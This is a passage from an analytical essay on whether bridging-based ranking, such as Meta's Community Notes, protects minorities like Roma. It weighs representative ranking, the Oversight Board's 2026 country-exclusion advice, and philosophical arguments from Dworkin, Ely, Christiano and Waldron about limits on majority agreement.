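| Diverse approval among left, center and right | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Qualities of the text, such as respect and reasoning | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

The result for diverse approval matters most here. Choosing comments by their lowest approval rate among the left, center and right excluded about one participant in seven. Adding the guarantee brought most of these people back and reduced diverse approval only slightly. Revel and colleagues prove that with eight slots, the representative list could in the worst case have only an eighth of the diverse approval of the unrestricted one. The loss was small in the test because one or two comments were always enough to satisfy the guarantee, as one would expect when opinions fall into a few large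 clusters.

The study re-ranked old comments, so it does not show how users would react. Most of the approvals were also predicted, because each participant had voted on only a few comments. A wrong prediction could make a small group appear satisfied when it is not. With eight slots, a group had to include at least 12.5% of participants to have a claim to representation, and most of the minorities discussed here are smaller than that.

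The method helps a target group mainly when bridging withholds a correction, because it gives supporters of an unpopular view a chance to see it represented. It does not remove a hostile comment that both left and right like. It can even bring back a hostile comment that bridging had excluded, because people who share a prejudice can also claim a slot. With eight slots, a far-right group with 15% of users is guaranteed representation, but a Roma minority with 3% is not.

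It also suits comments better than notes. Readers expect a list of comments to contain opinions they reject, but a note appears under a post as context that people across the divide have found helpful. If every large group could claim a note, platforms would have to publish some that most people consider false. In its comment to the Oversight Board, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network suggested that notes by certified fact-checkers could appear automatically, or that fact-checkers' ratings could count for more. An accurate note about Roma could then appear despite opposition from a hostile side, but only if readers and the company accepted the fact-checkers' authority, which Meta has stopped relying on in the United States.

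### Not using bridging in some countries and crises

A platform can also keep bridging out of places where it is likely to do harm. The Oversight Board set out conditions for choosing such places in its March 2026 opinion on Community Notes.

| Condition in the country | The Board's advice |
|---|---|
| Crisis or protracted conflict | Do not introduce notes |
| Repressive government and weak civil society | Leave out until Meta shows that contributors' privacy is safe |
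| History of large disinformation networks | Leave out at first |
| Persistent obstacles to internet access | Leave out |
| Languages that Meta cannot yet support | Delay |
| Major elections where Meta's safeguards are insufficient | Do not introduce before or during the election |
| Violent divisions that do not fit a single axis | Use "extreme caution" and test first |

The Board advised Meta to give more weight to the risk that notes cause harm than to the risk that they fail to prevent it. It warned that in a conflict, two dominant groups may agree on a note that incites violence against a third. The Board also learned that Meta had no plan for changing or suspending notes during a crisis.

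Several of these conditions would each have ruled out Myanmar in 2017. They would do much less to protect Roma in Italy or the Czech Republic, which are peaceful democracies with good internet access. Only the advice on divisions that do not fit a single axis comes close to describing their situation, and it concerns divisions that lead to violence. The Board suggests consulting V-Dem, a research project that rates how polarized countries are, but concedes that V-Dem's figures show less about what people are divided over. A prejudice that almost everyone shares would not make a country look polarized. Surveys that report each side's opinion of particular minorities would be a better guide.

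How much people lose when their country is left out depends on what alternatives they have. The Board notes that some countries have few or no professional fact-checkers, and that notes could help users in repressive states challenge official propaganda if contributors stayed anonymous. The loss is probably small in fast-moving crises. During the 2024 riots in Britain that followed the Southport stabbings, five prominent accounts that had spread false information published 1,060 posts on X, and only one of those posts received a Community Note, according to research the Board cites. Another study found that notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the original post.

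Ranked feeds are different because a platform that rejects bridging still has to order posts somehow. Going back to ranking by engagement would restore the system that spread hatred of the Rohingya. A chronological feed, or one limited to accounts that users follow, would be a safer alternative to compare with bridging.

Meta replied in *Community Notes PAO* (2026) that it would implement the Board's recommendation "in part". It promised to consider the Board's criteria and report on its progress, but as of June 2026 it had not published its own criteria or named any country it would leave out.

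### Who decides which shared views are prejudice

All of these safeguards except representative ranking require someone to decide which groups need protection or which opinions about them are unacceptable. A majority of voters can also agree to treat a minority badly, and political philosophers have long debated this problem. Three of them give different reasons for limiting what agreement can achieve.

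In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin distinguishes personal preferences, about what people want for themselves, from external preferences, about what they want others to have. He argues that if a government gives weight to the wish that a despised group should have less, the group's members no longer count as equals, because their share depends on what others think of them. He sees rights as protecting them from decisions that probably rest on such wishes.

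Many ratings on social media express external preferences, which are preferences about what happens to other people. Someone who likes a post demanding that refugees leave is expressing one, while someone who marks a scam warning as helpful wants to avoid being cheated. A person who supports a correction about Roma may also be acting on an external preference, so discarding all such preferences would remove much of the support for the correction along with the support for the attack. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart also objected that counting each person's wishes once treats people equally, and that refusing to count some wishes does not. Dworkin accepted that personal and external preferences often cannot be separated in practice, so his argument is a better reason for a content rule against certain kinds of claims than for filtering individual ratings.

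John Hart Ely's *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), a book about American courts, builds on a footnote in a 1938 decision where the Supreme Court suggested that judges should look more closely at laws affecting "discrete and insular minorities". Ely reasons that a minority can normally protect itself by forming alliances, since most parties need partners sooner or later. Prejudice can prevent this by making others unwilling to see any shared interests. Ely thinks courts may then repair the process without claiming to know better than voters what is good for society.

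This fits bridging closely, because a target group is reasonably safe as long as one side will defend it. It also suggests intervening when a group has been unable to find allies on either side. Bruce Ackerman, another legal scholar, replied in 1985 that discrete and insular groups are often the ones best able to organize, and that hidden and scattered minorities can be worse off. A safeguard that relies on recognizable communities and their representatives would probably protect Roma better than sex workers, who are more hidden and scattered.

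Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), looks at results instead of motives. A persistent minority is a group that loses nearly every vote, so that others shape the society it lives in with little regard for its interests. Christiano argues that this weakens democracy's authority over the group, since democracy earns that authority by publicly treating people as equals. This idea is practical for bridging because researchers could measure how often notes that Roma contributors find helpful get published, and compare that with the rate for notes that other contributors find helpful. They would not have to prove prejudice, so the test would also cover cases like FOSTA-SESTA, where supporters meant well.

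The main objection to these limits is that they again require someone to judge which opinions are acceptable, and people turned to bridging partly because they did not trust companies or experts to do that. Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar, made a similar argument against Ely in 1980, pointing out that burglars are also an unpopular minority that loses in politics, yet nobody thinks courts should protect them from laws against burglary. Distinguishing Roma from burglars requires judging whether people's disapproval is justified. Christiano's measure has the same problem, since most notes by people who believe that vaccines contain microchips also fail.

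The Turkish survey shows how hard it can be to decide which statements are prejudiced, since people can want Syrians to return after the war without being prejudiced against them. If officials removed that statement from a consultation, they would hide a widely held opinion from the public and give those who hold it reason to distrust the process.

Jeremy Waldron's essay *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) develops this worry into a general argument. Waldron argues that people disagree in good faith about what rights require, and that letting a few judges decide gives fewer people a say without ending the disagreement. The argument is strong, but he makes it for societies in which most people take minority rights seriously, and he accepts that widespread prejudice may call for different arrangements. His objection is therefore weakest when left and right share hostility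 toward a minority.

Defenders of limits can also reply that bridging already depends on contested judgments. Someone chose to bridge left and right instead of Buddhists and Muslims, set the threshold for publication and decided which accounts could rate. Adding a protection for minorities is another such choice, and an explicit choice is easier to challenge than one that results from a clustering procedure. This reply answers the claim that bridging is neutral, but it does not show that any particular limit is right.

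A narrow rule would leave less to dispute. It could bar calls for violence, slurs and false claims that a whole group is criminal, while allowing arguments about how many refugees a country should accept. It would allow the Turkish statement to stay in the consultation, but would block a note claiming that Syrians commit most crimes if the evidence contradicted it. Many harmful items would still get through, including misleading selections of true stories.

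The choice of decision-maker matters as much as the wording. Raters, a representative citizens' panel and a company that follows election results cannot reliably correct a prejudice they share. A panel could include more members of the target group than their share of the population, and be required to publish its reasons. Decision-makers could also apply international human rights law, which does not depend on current public opinion in one country. The Oversight Board already uses it to assess Meta's policies, although people who know the local language and history still need to interpret its general principles. The Board's policy advice does not bind Meta, so the company can still change its content rules when it believes that public opinion has moved.
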